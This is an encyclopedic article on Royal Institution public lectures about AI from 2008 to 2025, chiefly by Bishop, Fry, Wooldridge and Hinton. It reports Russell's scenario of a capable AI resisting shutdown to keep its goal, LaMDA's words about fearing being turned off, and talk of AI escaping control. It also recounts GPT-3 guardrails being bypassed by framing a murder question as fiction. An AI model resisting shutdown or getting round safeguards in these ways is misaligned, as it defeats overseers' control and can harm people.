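# The Royal Institution's talks on artificial intelligence and AI risk

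## The Royal Institution, its lectures and its AI talks before 2023

The Royal Institution of Great Britain, or Ri, is an independent science charity in London that holds public lectures and posts many of them on YouTube. It occupies a listed building at 21 Albemarle Street in Mayfair and received its royal charter in 1800, according to its *What's on* page. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, is a separate body that has run its own AI lectures. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences has rooms in the Ri's building, but its events are not Ri talks.

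Speakers at the Royal Institution were explaining artificial intelligence to the public by 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT was released. Later talks included the 2023 Christmas Lectures on AI and a 2025 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

### Discourses, evening talks and Christmas Lectures

The Royal Institution (Ri) has held its most formal lecture, the Discourse, since 1825. Michael Faraday gave more than a hundred Discourses, and J. J. Thomson announced the electron at one. The speaker begins at exactly 7.30pm, without an introduction. Staff lock the speaker in a room ten minutes beforehand, supposedly because somebody once tried to escape. The host of a December 2023 Discourse told the audience to expect darkness and silence until a soft bell at 7.30, according to a transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site.

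Ordinary evening talks have a looser format. Many are by authors with a new book, some are panels, and most leave time for audience questions.

The Christmas Lectures are a yearly series for young people, now on the BBC. The Open University's *Watch this year's Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* credits Faraday with founding them in 1825. But according to the summary of a 2014 Ri talk about the lectures, John Millington gave the first one that December and Faraday began two years later. The summary appears in *All Seasons*, TheTVDB's user-edited catalogue of Ri videos. Yearly television broadcasts started with the 1966/67 series.

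The Royal Institution usually sells tickets to a talk before releasing it free on YouTube. People can buy a seat in the theatre or a livestream ticket, which costs between £3 and £20, and ticket holders can rewatch the recording for two weeks. The Institution then tries to put the video on YouTube "within a couple months' time". Older talks took longer. Chris Bishop's AI lecture of October 2016 went up the following May, and Hannah Fry's of November 2018 went up in April 2019, so online viewers heard claims about a fast-moving field that were already months old.

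The Royal Institution does not livestream every talk. Its listings mark some events "In-person" and others "In-person / Livestream", and several talks from the 2010s survive only as podcasts. The theatre holds a few hundred people, so most of the audience must be on YouTube. In a job advertisement on its *Work with us* page that closed on 17 November 2026, the Royal Institution said its channel had "almost 1.8m" subscribers.

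The Royal Institution states in its event terms that speakers represent their own views and not necessarily its own. None of these talks is therefore an institutional position, whether a Microsoft laboratory director speaks enthusiastically about AI or a Nobel laureate warns about it. But the Institution chooses whom to invite, so the programme is fair evidence of what its organisers thought the public should hear about.

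### Neural networks and large language models

Nearly every speaker has had to explain neural networks, which are programs made of many simple linked units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the link it came along, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and link strengths w₁ and w₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, plus a constant that sets how easily the unit responds. One unit can do very little, but layers of them, each feeding the next, can turn the brightness values of a photograph into the label "cat".

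A program sets the link strengths automatically. It starts with random ones, so the network's first answers are usually bad. After each example, a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the error and calculates, for every link, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have made the answer less wrong. The program then adjusts all the links slightly and moves to the next example. The aim is for the network to give correct answers on examples it has never met, and after millions of these steps it often does.

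A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting the next. After this initial training, developers train it further to answer questions helpfully instead of just continuing the text.

Early audiences needed this groundwork. Only one in ten people in the UK recognised the term "machine learning" in research that preceded the Royal Society's 2018 lecture series, *You and AI*.

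### Four labels for the talks

Four labels make it possible to compare talks given years apart:

- **Mainly explanation:** the speaker teaches how the technology works or where it came from.
- **Uses and benefits:** the speaker describes what AI can do for medicine, science, business or daily life.
- **Near-term harm:** the subject is damage that AI does now or could do soon, such as bias, false information, lost privacy or lost jobs.
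- **Long-term risk:** the subject is the danger that AI systems more capable than people escape human control.

Each talk's label reflects what takes up most of its time. A lecture that spends fifty minutes on neural networks and two on the end of the world counts as explanation, whatever its title. For some older talks, little survives except the announcement, which organisers write beforehand to sell tickets. Labels based only on an announcement are provisional.

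A talk on 24 February 2011 shows why caution is needed. The Lecture List has Ben Hammersley giving *AI will kill us all* at the Ri that evening, as the last in a series of three that he curated. The announcement is about what AI, robots and online crowds could do to countries and to the relations between them. Because that subject is political, the talk fits near-term harm better, although its title suggests purely long-term risk. This classification is uncertain.

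### Chris Bishop on machines that learn from data

Christopher Bishop spoke regularly at the Ri long before AI was fashionable. He trained as a physicist, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and also gave the Ri family shows about fireworks, explosives and rockets. Bishop (2008) used the last of his five Christmas Lectures, *Hi-tech trek*, to show children how computers could learn from examples, as people do. The successes he cited at that date were handwriting recognition and web search.

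He returned to the subject for an adult audience in a Discourse on Friday 28 October 2016. The description of the video, *Artificial Intelligence, the History and Future* (Bishop, 2017), mentions "recent technology breakthroughs" and "exciting opportunities" but no dangers. An audience member gave a fuller account in a blog post, *artificial intelligence* (2016), soon after the talk.

Bishop opened with programs that had beaten people at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and go, and with a DeepMind system that had learned arcade games from little more than the images on the screen. He also jokingly defined artificial intelligence as whatever intelligence computers do not have yet.

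The demonstration that people remembered was a film recommender. It used a huge table with a row for every viewer and a column for every film. Almost every cell was empty, because nobody has seen more than a small fraction of all films. The program filled in a newcomer's blanks from the ratings of people with similar tastes, without a programmer having told it what a thriller was, and each further hint about the newcomer's taste improved its guesses. Film posters jumped about on the Ri's screen as the program revised its estimates.

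From there he went back to the 1950s and the perceptron, an early neural network, which he showed in a photograph as racks of wiring with components the size of jam jars. A perceptron has a single layer of adjustable links and can solve only a limited class of problems. Researchers later found out how to train networks with two such layers, which could do more, and deep learning is the same idea with many. (The blogger counts "hidden layers" instead, and comes out one too high for the perceptron.)

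Bishop said the main change by 2016 was in the supply of data and computing power. Programmers had once tried to write down the logic of a problem, but now they could collect examples and let the machine find the pattern. Expert hints still helped, such as those on how to structure a visual image, but he thought even these might soon be unnecessary. That view has held up very well, as large language models learned grammar from raw text without linguists writing in the rules.

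He spent part of the hour on probability, which he regards as the foundation of the field. He used trick dice to show how poorly people judge it by intuition. Die A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. In one well-known set, die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Each die beats the next, and C beats A, in five throws out of nine.

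In a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Bishop explained why probability matters so much. In his view, a learning machine has a model of the world with degrees of uncertainty, and data reduce that uncertainty according to Bayes' theorem. A film recommender, for example, makes such updates repeatedly. Suppose that 30% of viewers like westerns, that 80% of those people enjoy a certain film, and that only 20% of everyone else does. If a new viewer enjoys the film, the chance that this person likes westerns rises from 30% to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

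In the same interview he warned that data alone are never enough. The No Free Lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm is better than any other, so a machine learns only by combining data with assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, it can be very confident and mistaken. He concluded that researchers should look for the best technique for each problem instead of one universal algorithm, but he allowed that deep networks might prove "quite generic and broadly applicable", a possibility that turned out to matter more than his advice.

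Bishop said little about risk in the Discourse. He called himself an optimist and described computing as a force for good, giving the example of a program that could make a busy radiologist ten times faster. One listener's account, *artificial intelligence*, calls the ending "a bit too glib" and the treatment of social problems dismissive, and adds that one would expect as much from somebody at Microsoft. This is a single, grumpy reaction, but nothing in the official description contradicts it. The talk fits the category of mainly explanation, with a good deal about uses and benefits.

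Two years later he had more to say about harm. He told Microsoft Research about work on fairness, transparency, the privacy of medical data and "bad actors" who attack any service with millions of users, all of them near-term concerns. He still thought human-level intelligence was "a long way" off. He called the excitement about AI "not incorrect, it's just misplaced", because he saw the real revolution as people being able to train software instead of writing it step by step. He was right about the revolution, but his prediction about human-level intelligence looks much less safe given that ChatGPT came out almost exactly four years after the interview.

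### Robots, crime and algorithms, 2017 to 2018

AI came up often after Bishop. These are the talks in TheTVDB's catalogue for 2017 and 2018 that deal mainly with AI or algorithms.

| Date | Speakers | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2017 | Raja Chatila, Alan Winfield | Whether robots can make moral judgements | Near-term harm |
| 30 June 2017 | Nick Jennings | Partnerships between people and AI | Uses and benefits |
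| 8 May 2018 | Gloria Laycock, Mark Girolami, Adrian Weller | Predicting and preventing crime | Near-term harm |
| 16 May 2018 | Martha Imprialou, Karina Vold, James Hewitt | "Augmented intelligence" | Uses and benefits |
| 17 May 2018 | David Sumpter | Algorithms that analyse and influence people | Near-term harm |
| 26 July 2018 | Zdenka Kuncic | Whether a device can replicate thinking | Mainly explanation |
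| 10 October 2018 | Alice Breeden, Diana Biggs, Gina Neff | Diversity, and bias in machine learning | Near-term harm |
| 30 November 2018 | Hannah Fry | Whether computers should run the world | Near-term harm |

Most of these labels are based on announcements, and a few could change. The crime panel, for example, was as much about what police might gain from prediction as about whether anyone should trust the machine. But the talks clearly leaned towards present-day harm, unlike Bishop's optimistic Discourse. According to the announcement for the October 2018 panel, women made up only 12–15% of the engineers building the internet, and systems that learn from data could make existing biases worse.

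In the talk *Should computers run the world?*, Fry, a mathematician at University College London, describes "the good, the bad and the downright ugly" of algorithms and asks whether they improve on the people they replace. The video lasts 36 minutes, and TheTVDB's *Should Computers Run the World?* (2020) dates its release to 17 April 2019.

Fry built her talk around individual cases. The chapter list in Class Central's *Should Computers Run the World?*, a course directory's entry for the video, begins with pigeons that diagnose breast cancer. It then covers the weaknesses of human decision-making, a criminal case and "the Idaho case", and ends with breast cancer again and the Nun Study, a long-running project on ageing that linked the language nuns had used in their youth to dementia decades later. In Idaho, a state formula had cut the care budgets of disabled people, who took the state to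 court and won. The examples show that software can find warning signs that people miss, but can also do real damage when officials defer to a number they cannot explain. In the abstract for a talk a month earlier, the University of Cambridge's *Hello World*, Fry had asked readers whether they would trust an algorithm to send someone to jail or to diagnose cancer.

At a Royal Society of Arts event in 2018, reported by DataIQ, at least two people asked whether AI would wipe out the human race. Fry answered that there were "more pressing concerns than evil AI" and repeated the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of the fear to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. She added that nobody had yet replicated even a worm's brain. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a machine need not copy a brain to outperform one, and the chess and go programs in Bishop's lecture had already outperformed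 people at those games.

For 2011 to 2015, 2017 and 2018, the catalogue lists no talk announced as being about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The announcement for a June 2017 panel on how the world might end, held to mark Asteroid Day, did not mention AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who became one of the best-known campaigners on AI risk, spoke at the Ri in January 2014 about whether the universe is made of mathematics. Somebody may have raised superintelligence in 2016, or between 2019 and 2022.

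## The 2023 lectures on generative AI and the Christmas Lectures

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A year later the Royal Institution devoted a Discourse and the Christmas Lectures to AI, and Mike Wooldridge delivered all of them. He is a computer scientist at Oxford and was then also director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He had worked in the field for more than thirty years, mostly on systems in which several programs with different goals interact.

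The Discourse took place on 6 December 2023 and was also the last of that year's Turing Lectures, the Turing Institute's public series. The video is the Royal Institution's *What's the future for generative AI?* (2023), and VoiceTube has a transcript that includes half an hour of questions. Generative AI means programs that produce new text, images or other content.

### How Wooldridge explained language models

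Wooldridge began with face recognition. Developers train a neural network on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as a photograph of Alan Turing and the words "Alan Turing". People who tag friends on social media make such pairs for large companies. One artificial neuron might respond only to red in a single pixel, and the next might respond when most of its incoming signals are red. He admitted that nobody understands in detail how such tiny tasks add up to recognising a face.

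Researchers had the idea of neural networks in the 1940s, but it became practical only around 2005, when they had better methods, far more data and cheap computing. Progress sped up around 2012, when they realised that graphics chips, made for video games, suit the arithmetic these networks need.

Technology companies then found that bigger networks with more data did better, so they multiplied data and computing power by ten, then by ten again. Wooldridge thought this crude and would have preferred the advances to come from science. As a student he had worked in symbolic AI, which tries to write down knowledge and conscious reasoning in a form a computer can use. Symbolic AI treats intelligence as a problem of knowledge, whereas the new approach, which he called "big AI", is a bet that it is a problem of data.

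The other ingredient was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Wooldridge named its main innovation, attention, without explaining it. As the network processes each word in a passage, attention lets it give different weights to the other words. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network can give "trophy" a large weight when processing "it".

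He then described how OpenAI built GPT-3, the model it announced in June 2020:

1. The developers collect text, starting with a download of the web that follows every link from every page. GPT-3's training text came to about 500 billion words and took in everything from advertising brochures to the minutes of university meetings.
2. Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars run for months to train the network on this text. No British or American university could afford this, he said.
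3. A user types a prompt, and the model continues it with whatever is most plausible.

Wooldridge compared the last step to text prediction on his phone. When he types "I'm going to be" in a message to his wife, the phone suggests "late" or "in the pub", because those are the words he has usually typed next. GPT-3 does the same on a far larger scale.

Some of his figures need correcting. He said that reading the training text at a thousand words an hour would take more than a thousand years, but it would take about 57,000 years without a break. He also said that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were not far off the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion. Parameters are roughly the strengths of the links between artificial neurons, so it makes more sense to compare them with the brain's connections. By his own figures, a neuron can have up to 8,000 connections, so a brain may have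 hundreds of trillions, far more than GPT-3 has parameters.

GPT-3 surprised researchers by doing things nobody had trained it to do. Wooldridge showed its answers to common-sense questions from the 1990s. Given that Tom was three inches taller than Dick and that Harry was two inches shorter than Dick, it worked out a difference of five inches between Tom and Harry. It also answered correctly that Tom cannot be taller than himself and that fish cannot run. But it wrongly answered that two siblings could each be taller than the other, and that people invented cars before ships. Twenty years earlier, researchers had been writing the rules for "taller than" by hand. Wooldridge called such unplanned skills emergent capabilities, and warned that they are hard to test because the answers are often somewhere on the web.

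### Failures and harms

The first failure he described was an early language model's false claim that he had taken his first degree at Cambridge. The model had processed thousands of biographies of Oxford and Cambridge professors, so Cambridge was a good guess. A reader might have checked an implausible answer such as "Uzbekistan". He considered this mixture of fluency and plausible error very dangerous, and said that anyone using a model for serious work must check its facts, even if checking takes longer than doing the work without the model.

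Another of Wooldridge's examples concerned guardrails, the filters that developers add to block harmful requests and answers, which he compared to gaffer tape on an engine. In 2020 somebody asked GPT-3 for a foolproof way to murder his wife, and it listed five methods. OpenAI blocked the question, but a couple of weeks later somebody else asked on behalf of a character in a novel and got five again.

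The example he most wanted people to remember was a film of a Tesla's display. Stop signs seemed to be flying towards the car because it was following a lorry that was carrying them. No such lorry had been in the training data. He concluded that neural networks do very badly outside their training data, and that a chatbot has no mind and does no reasoning at all. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, since people also misread unfamiliar scenes. It is also hard to reconcile with the height questions, which he had just called a genuine surprise.

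His list of harms was long:

- **Bias and abuse:** models absorb racism and misogyny from sites such as Reddit. Most of the text is North American, and languages with little presence online lose out. For some of them the main digital texts are religious, and he found the idea of an Old Testament language model "a little bit terrifying".
- **Copyright:** some well-known authors typed in the opening paragraph of a book and got the next five back. Even without copying, a model could fill the internet with imitation Harry Potter novels the day after the first one came out.
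- **Privacy:** European data protection law lets people ask for their data to be removed, but nobody can snip one person out of a neural network.
- **Responsibility:** he feared that armed forces would blame the machine when an autonomous weapon bombed the wrong building. In his view the people who deploy a system are responsible, and its developers must make sure that it is fit for its purpose. He doubted that chatbots were fit to give medical advice.

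When an audience member asked about climate change, Wooldridge replied that flying 20,000 researchers to a conference was probably a bigger problem for his profession than training models. That comparison leaves out the energy that trained models use to answer hundreds of millions of users.

Another question was about models that learn from other models' output. Colleagues of his had trained each generation of a model on text from the one before, and after about five generations the output was gibberish. They called this model collapse. He took it as evidence that human writing still had something machine text lacked, even when readers could not tell them apart.

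### General intelligence and consciousness

Wooldridge admitted that he had not taken general AI very seriously until 2020. He now distinguished four versions of it, and thought that people had quietly moved from discussing the most ambitious version to the least ambitious.

| What the AI can do | His view in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Anything a person can, including physical work | Not imminent |
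| Any mental task | Not there, but much closer than four years earlier |
| Any task that people carry out in language | Not far off |
| Language tasks, with specialist software for the rest | Plausible within a couple of years |

The obstacle to the first version was the physical world. A colleague had told Wooldridge that the first company to build a machine that could safely load a dishwasher would be worth a trillion dollars, but that it would not happen soon, and Wooldridge agreed. He said that, of the many human abilities on his chart, researchers had "really nailed" only understanding and writing ordinary text. Google had announced its Gemini model that same day and claimed that it could plan and reason mathematically. Wooldridge said he looked forward to seeing how good it was.

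When somebody asked whether AI could become superhuman, he said he always dreaded this question. He explained the singularity, the idea that a machine as intelligent as people could improve its own code, surpass them and then escape their control. He thought it "simply good sense" to take the possibility seriously and suggested designing AI to be helpful from the start, but added that many researchers did not expect a singularity. The exchange took about two minutes.

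Wooldridge spent longer on consciousness. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had announced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, after it produced sentences about being afraid of being turned off. Wooldridge replied with a thought experiment in which someone leaves a conversation with ChatGPT and goes on holiday for two weeks. The program does nothing at all while they are away, so it doesn't get bored or wonder where they are. He argued that no sensible definition of sentience could include such a program.

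The argument is weaker than he made it sound. It shows that nothing happens between prompts, but the disputed question is whether the program feels anything while it is working. A person under a general anaesthetic does not wonder where anybody is either, but is conscious again afterwards. He also used Thomas Nagel's test, which counts a thing as conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. He said there is nothing it is like to be ChatGPT because it has never experienced the world, but this assumes the answer to the question of whether it can have experiences. He had just told the audience that scientists have no idea how brains produce experience, which is a reason to be less sure about machines.

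The lecture was mainly explanation, with a substantial part on near-term harm.

### The three Christmas Lectures

BBC Four broadcast *The Truth about AI* on 26, 27 and 28 December 2023. According to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, the intended viewers were aged 11 to 17, and the series usually gets three million views a year. Wooldridge told an interviewer for BBC Science Focus' *'Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?'* that he wanted to show young people there was "nothing to be afraid of". The Royal Institution's team had told him that tradition required an explosion and a dog.

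The first lecture, "How to build an intelligent machine", opened with Ai-Da, a robot with a realistic human face, painting his portrait. This was an odd choice, since he had said in the same BBC Science Focus interview that AI should never be presented as a human being because people then feel differently about how they treat it.

He showed real neurons and then an artificial network made of containers that filled with liquid, as Smith (2024) describes in *The Truth about AI*. When enough liquid arrived, the "neuron" became active. The liquid represents the weighted total of a unit's inputs. Suppose a container needs three litres, and one pipe can bring two litres while a second can bring one. Neither is enough alone, so the unit responds only when both inputs are present. If the first pipe is widened to bring three litres, the unit responds to that input by itself. Training a network means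 adjusting its weights, which correspond to the widths of the pipes.

The drones used the same kind of learning. The audience watched them learn to recognise structures in the lecture theatre and fly through them without a pilot.

The live imitation game was based on Turing's 1950 proposal, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner. Turing thought that if the judge cannot tell whether the partner is a person or a machine, we should accept that the machine has something like human intelligence. In the live version, the audience had to distinguish a language model from a teenager. Wooldridge had said at the Discourse that trials were closer than people might think. By then he regarded the test as "a historical note", because machines could clearly produce human-like text and because the test covers only a small part of intelligence.

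The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 1/3* was mainly explanatory. Its guests included the science presenter Steve Mould, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere, and Tom Mustill, a biologist and film-maker who works on a project to decode whale communication.

**The second lecture**, "My AI life", was about uses and benefits. A dog called Freya and her handler demonstrated reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and repeats whatever brings a reward. In a simple version, the program keeps an estimate of how good each action is. After each attempt it changes the estimate by a fraction of the surprise:

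new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

If α is 0.5 and sitting earns a treat worth 1, the estimate for sitting rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The program chooses to sit more and more often and, like the dog, learns to do so without anyone explaining sitting to it.

Wooldridge then turned to games and medicine. Sony's AI researchers brought the racing game *Gran Turismo*, and the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3* also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who spoke about its Go program. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool represented AlphaFold, DeepMind's system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Other guests covered cancer treatment and the monitoring of Parkinson's disease. The artist Eric Drass made a picture with the audience, and Wooldridge asked whether its creator was the program, the person who used it, or the artists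 whose pictures it had learned from.

The third lecture, "The future of AI: dream or a nightmare?", dealt mostly with near-term harm. Wooldridge rode in a driverless car, and Paul Newman of Oxa, which makes software for such vehicles, was a guest. Wooldridge then discussed systems biased towards people who resemble their makers, fake news, and algorithms that feed people ever more extreme views. He demonstrated a deepfake, a convincing but false video of a person. The audience also had to decide how they felt about somebody kicking a robot dog.

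The lecture also touched on long-term risk, and the Royal Institution's summary of it asks whether AI in charge of weapons could accidentally start wars and threaten human survival. In that scenario, though, the catastrophe comes from people giving AI control of weapons, and the summary presents superintelligence mainly as a hope, for instance as a way to tackle climate change. The guests in the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* included Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of military technology, Kate Devlin, who studies relationships between people and machines, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known academics to warn that people could lose control of AI.

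In the Royal Institution's 14-minute companion video, *AI Expert answers YOUR Questions* (2023), Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a Harvard researcher who had worked at DeepMind, answered questions from people on London's streets. The video spends two minutes on the climate and just over one on safeguards. None of its nine headings mentions superintelligence, and together they suggest a focus on near-term harm.

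### What worried Wooldridge

In Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, he was asked whether people worry too much about what AI might become and too little about the humans in charge of it, and he answered "in short yes". He worried about people using ChatGPT to do bad things, not about ChatGPT doing them itself. He called a perfectly ethical machine a dream, because the humans who make it are flawed. He wanted governments to keep talking about global rules even though the richest companies and most powerful countries have different interests, and he gave the agreements on land mines as an example of what might be possible.

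He was blunter with Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* He said talk of existential risk could "suck all the air out of the room" and that nobody had given him a plausible scenario for it. He gave the example of a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor and gets bad advice from a chatbot without proper safeguards, and predicted that "people will die". He also expected misinformation to be a serious problem in the coming British, American and Indian elections.

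This interview appeared eight days after he had told the Discourse audience that it was good sense to take loss of control seriously. The two statements are compatible but differ greatly in emphasis. Years before he appeared in the third lecture, Russell had also published a scenario in which a very capable system with a badly chosen goal may resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal if it is off. That argument does not assume that the system has a mind or malice, so Wooldridge's usual answer, that there is no mind inside ChatGPT, does not address it.

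### The 2026 lecture and what still stands

Wooldridge won the Royal Society's prize for science communication and gave the prize lecture there on 18 February 2026. The lecture, though not a Royal Institution talk, is the best guide to his later views. In the abstract (Royal Society, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*, 2026), he calls AI systems remarkable but says they contradict themselves, have no sense of their own limits, are "comically suggestible" and cannot tell what is true. His title, *This is not the AI we were promised*, refers to the old expectation that AI would be relentlessly logical.

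Michael Wooldridge contrasted language models, which match patterns in huge amounts of data, with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out an exact answer to a well-defined problem. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) also reports his view that models have trouble revising their beliefs coherently when given new information, and have no awareness of time or the state of the world.

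A week later, Wooldridge was on the radio in the BBC Inside Science episode *Does new science get us closer to finding out how life on earth began?* (2026). He said the one thing he had wanted from OpenAI's GPT-5 was for it to admit when it did not know an answer. The presenter asked about a study in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then misbehaved in unrelated areas. Asked whether people should study these systems as they study animals, Wooldridge said no, because they are not creatures in any meaningful sense. He may well be right, but the finding is worrying either way, because it means that developers can change a model's behaviour in ways they did not intend.

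By March he was predicting that companies rushing to sell AI would cause a major disaster, such as a lethal software update for driverless cars or a breach of airline systems, according to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026). This forecast is much darker than the one he gave the children in 2023, though he still blames human haste.

Wooldridge's claims about reasoning have held up worst. In July 2026 AFP reported, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants have to write full proofs for six new problems, so a model cannot succeed by recalling answers. One can still call the process pattern matching, but in 2023 Wooldridge said that there was no reasoning at all and no more intelligence than in a phone's autocomplete. Anyone who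 believed him would have expected these systems to fail.

His point about truth is stronger, because models still state false things fluently. But he overstated it when he told the BBC that there is "no reason" for a model's answers to coincide with the truth. Developers reward correct answers in training, and much of the text that models learn from is accurate.

His 2023 forecast of language models that call on specialist software was right, and they are now in everyday use.

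The claim about physical work is still true. Getting full marks in mathematics does not help a robot load a dishwasher, and no machine can yet do everything that a carpenter or plumber does. No result has settled whether language models have minds, either. Geoffrey Hinton, who gave a Royal Institution lecture in 2025, thinks that they really understand what they are saying.

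## Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 lecture and interview on superintelligence

Hinton gave his Discourse, "Digital intelligence vs biological intelligence", to a sold-out theatre on Friday 30 May 2025. He had studied psychology at Cambridge, taken a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh and worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023. In 2023 he began warning that AI might escape human control. The Royal Institution advertised the lecture only as a comparison of artificial and biological intelligence, without mentioning those warnings. But Hinton told the audience, "If you sleep well tonight, you may not have understood this lecture," according to Mindplex's *Geoffrey Hinton on AI intelligence and superintelligence* (2025).

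Paying members of the Royal Institution's YouTube channel could watch Hinton's lecture a week before its public release in July or August 2025. The lecture, published as *Will AI outsmart human intelligence?*, became the channel's most-watched talk of the year, according to the Royal Institution's *Ri Wrapped 2025* (2025). The Royal Institution filmed a separate interview with Hinton, which was online by 5 September.

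Mindplex, a web magazine, covers both videos, though its writer does not share Hinton's fears and looks forward to superintelligent machines as the next phase of evolution. Three days after the Discourse, Hinton gave a similar lecture in Bristol. His abstract, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, states much of the argument. Long-term risk is the better label for the Discourse because, although Hinton spent a lot of it explaining how AI works, he did so to support a conclusion about losing control of AI.

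### A language model from 1985

Hinton starts his argument with two theories of what a word means. In one, the meaning is a set of features, so that "cat" might include "animal", "furry" and "small". In the other, the meaning is how the word relates to other words in sentences. In 1985 he built a tiny neural network that combined the two theories.

The network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 relations such as father and aunt. Each fact was a short sentence, such as "Colin has-father James", and the network had to predict the last word from the others. It represented each person by six numbers, called features, which were random at first. Back-propagation adjusted them after every wrong prediction. Nobody specified what the features should represent, but Hinton found that some had come to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family.

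In a simplified version with two features, the first is +1 for English people and −1 for Italians, and the second is the generation: 1 for grandparents, 2 for parents and 3 for children. Colin is then (+1, 3). "Has-father" keeps the nationality and subtracts one from the generation, which gives (+1, 2), an English person of the parents' generation. Further features, for sex and branch of the family, narrow the answer to James. The same arithmetic finds an Italian child's father, so the network can complete sentences that were not in its training data. In the published experiment, Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another.

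A large language model does this with tens of thousands of words and word fragments, and with many more layers. It gives each possible next word a score, s, for how well the word fits the predicted features, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = eˢ ÷ (the sum of eˢ over all possible words)

If the only candidates are "James", "Charles" and "Roberto", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. When the right answer is "James", training raises its score in proportion to the missing 16% and lowers the other two scores.

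The family-tree network is good evidence that a program can learn meaningful features just by predicting words. The claim that today's models work the same way is an inference. Family trees are unusually tidy, so a network that finds the rules behind them may reveal little about ordinary language. According to *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of online notes on a very similar lecture, Hinton answers that the method is the same and only the scale has changed. The success of large models supports his claim about the method, but researchers cannot read most of what a large model has learned as easily as he read those six numbers.

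### Whether the models understand

Hinton compares words to Lego blocks. With enough blocks, a child can build roughly any three-dimensional shape, and with enough words, a speaker can describe almost anything. Unlike Lego blocks, words have hundreds of dimensions and a flexible shape. They also have "hands", and each word must find others whose hands it can shake, according to *Frontiers of AI*, justunsix's audience notes on a talk Hinton gave in Toronto that June.

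In the sentence "The bat hung from the roof of the cave," the features of "bat" start as a compromise between the animal and the thing used in cricket. The network's early layers use "hung" and "cave" to shift those features towards the animal. This changes how "bat" fits with the other words, and later layers repeat the adjustment until all the words fit together. For Hinton, understanding a sentence consists of this process, in a machine or a person. "We are basically the same," he told the Royal Institution's audience, according to Mindplex.

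Engineers can measure how a network changes a word's features to suit the context, so that part is well established. The claim that human brains settle on a meaning in the same way is an inference that no experiment has confirmed. Language models also need far more text than any child hears, which suggests that models and people learn differently.

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely words without any grasp of what the words mean. Mike Wooldridge said something similar in the same theatre in 2023. Hinton calls the parrot idea "crazy" in the abstract for *Living with Alien Beings*, a lecture at MIT. He argues that models don't store sentences. They store ways of turning words into features, and ways for those features to interact, so they create every sentence afresh. This is overstated, because models have reproduced passages from well-known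 books word for word. The link strengths can evidently hold a text without a file that contains a copy of it.

Hinton has a better answer to the complaint that models make things up. In another lecture, which Stellar Moments' *Hinton Living with Alien Beings* summarises, he compared models to John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about Watergate before anyone could check his account against President Nixon's secret tapes. Dean described meetings that had never happened and attributed remarks to the wrong people, but he was honestly reconstructing events from memory. Hinton thinks models do the same. The comparison shows that confident mistakes don't prove that a model fails to understand, though they don't prove that it understands either.

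The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that, after a talk in October 2023, computer science student Shalev Lifshitz argued with Hinton about whether AI models understand. Lifshitz remained "on the fence" afterwards because he thought the answer depended on the definition. That seems right. Current models very often understand if that means using what a sentence says to answer new questions, but Hinton has not shown that they go through the same process as a human brain, which is another possible definition.

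### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton became alarmed in 2023 partly because he had concluded that digital machines have an advantage brains can never match. There would be less reason to fear models if they only understood language as well as people do.

Different digital computers can run exactly the same model. This takes precisely made hardware and a lot of energy, but the model can outlive any particular machine, so Hinton calls it immortal. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but its connection strengths suit only its own neurons, so its knowledge dies with it. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) suggested building computers that work more like brains, with cheap, low-power circuits whose quirks the software learns to exploit. Nobody could then move the software to another machine. Hinton dismisses the idea of uploading a human mind to a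 computer for the same reason. Mindplex's writer objects that a copy would only need to be good enough, not exact.

Identical copies of a model can also share what they learn. Suppose two copies both have a link of strength 0.50. One trains on legal texts, which would change the link by +0.04, and the other trains on medical texts, which would change it by −0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the link to 0.51. When thousands of copies do this for every link, each gains from what all the others trained on.

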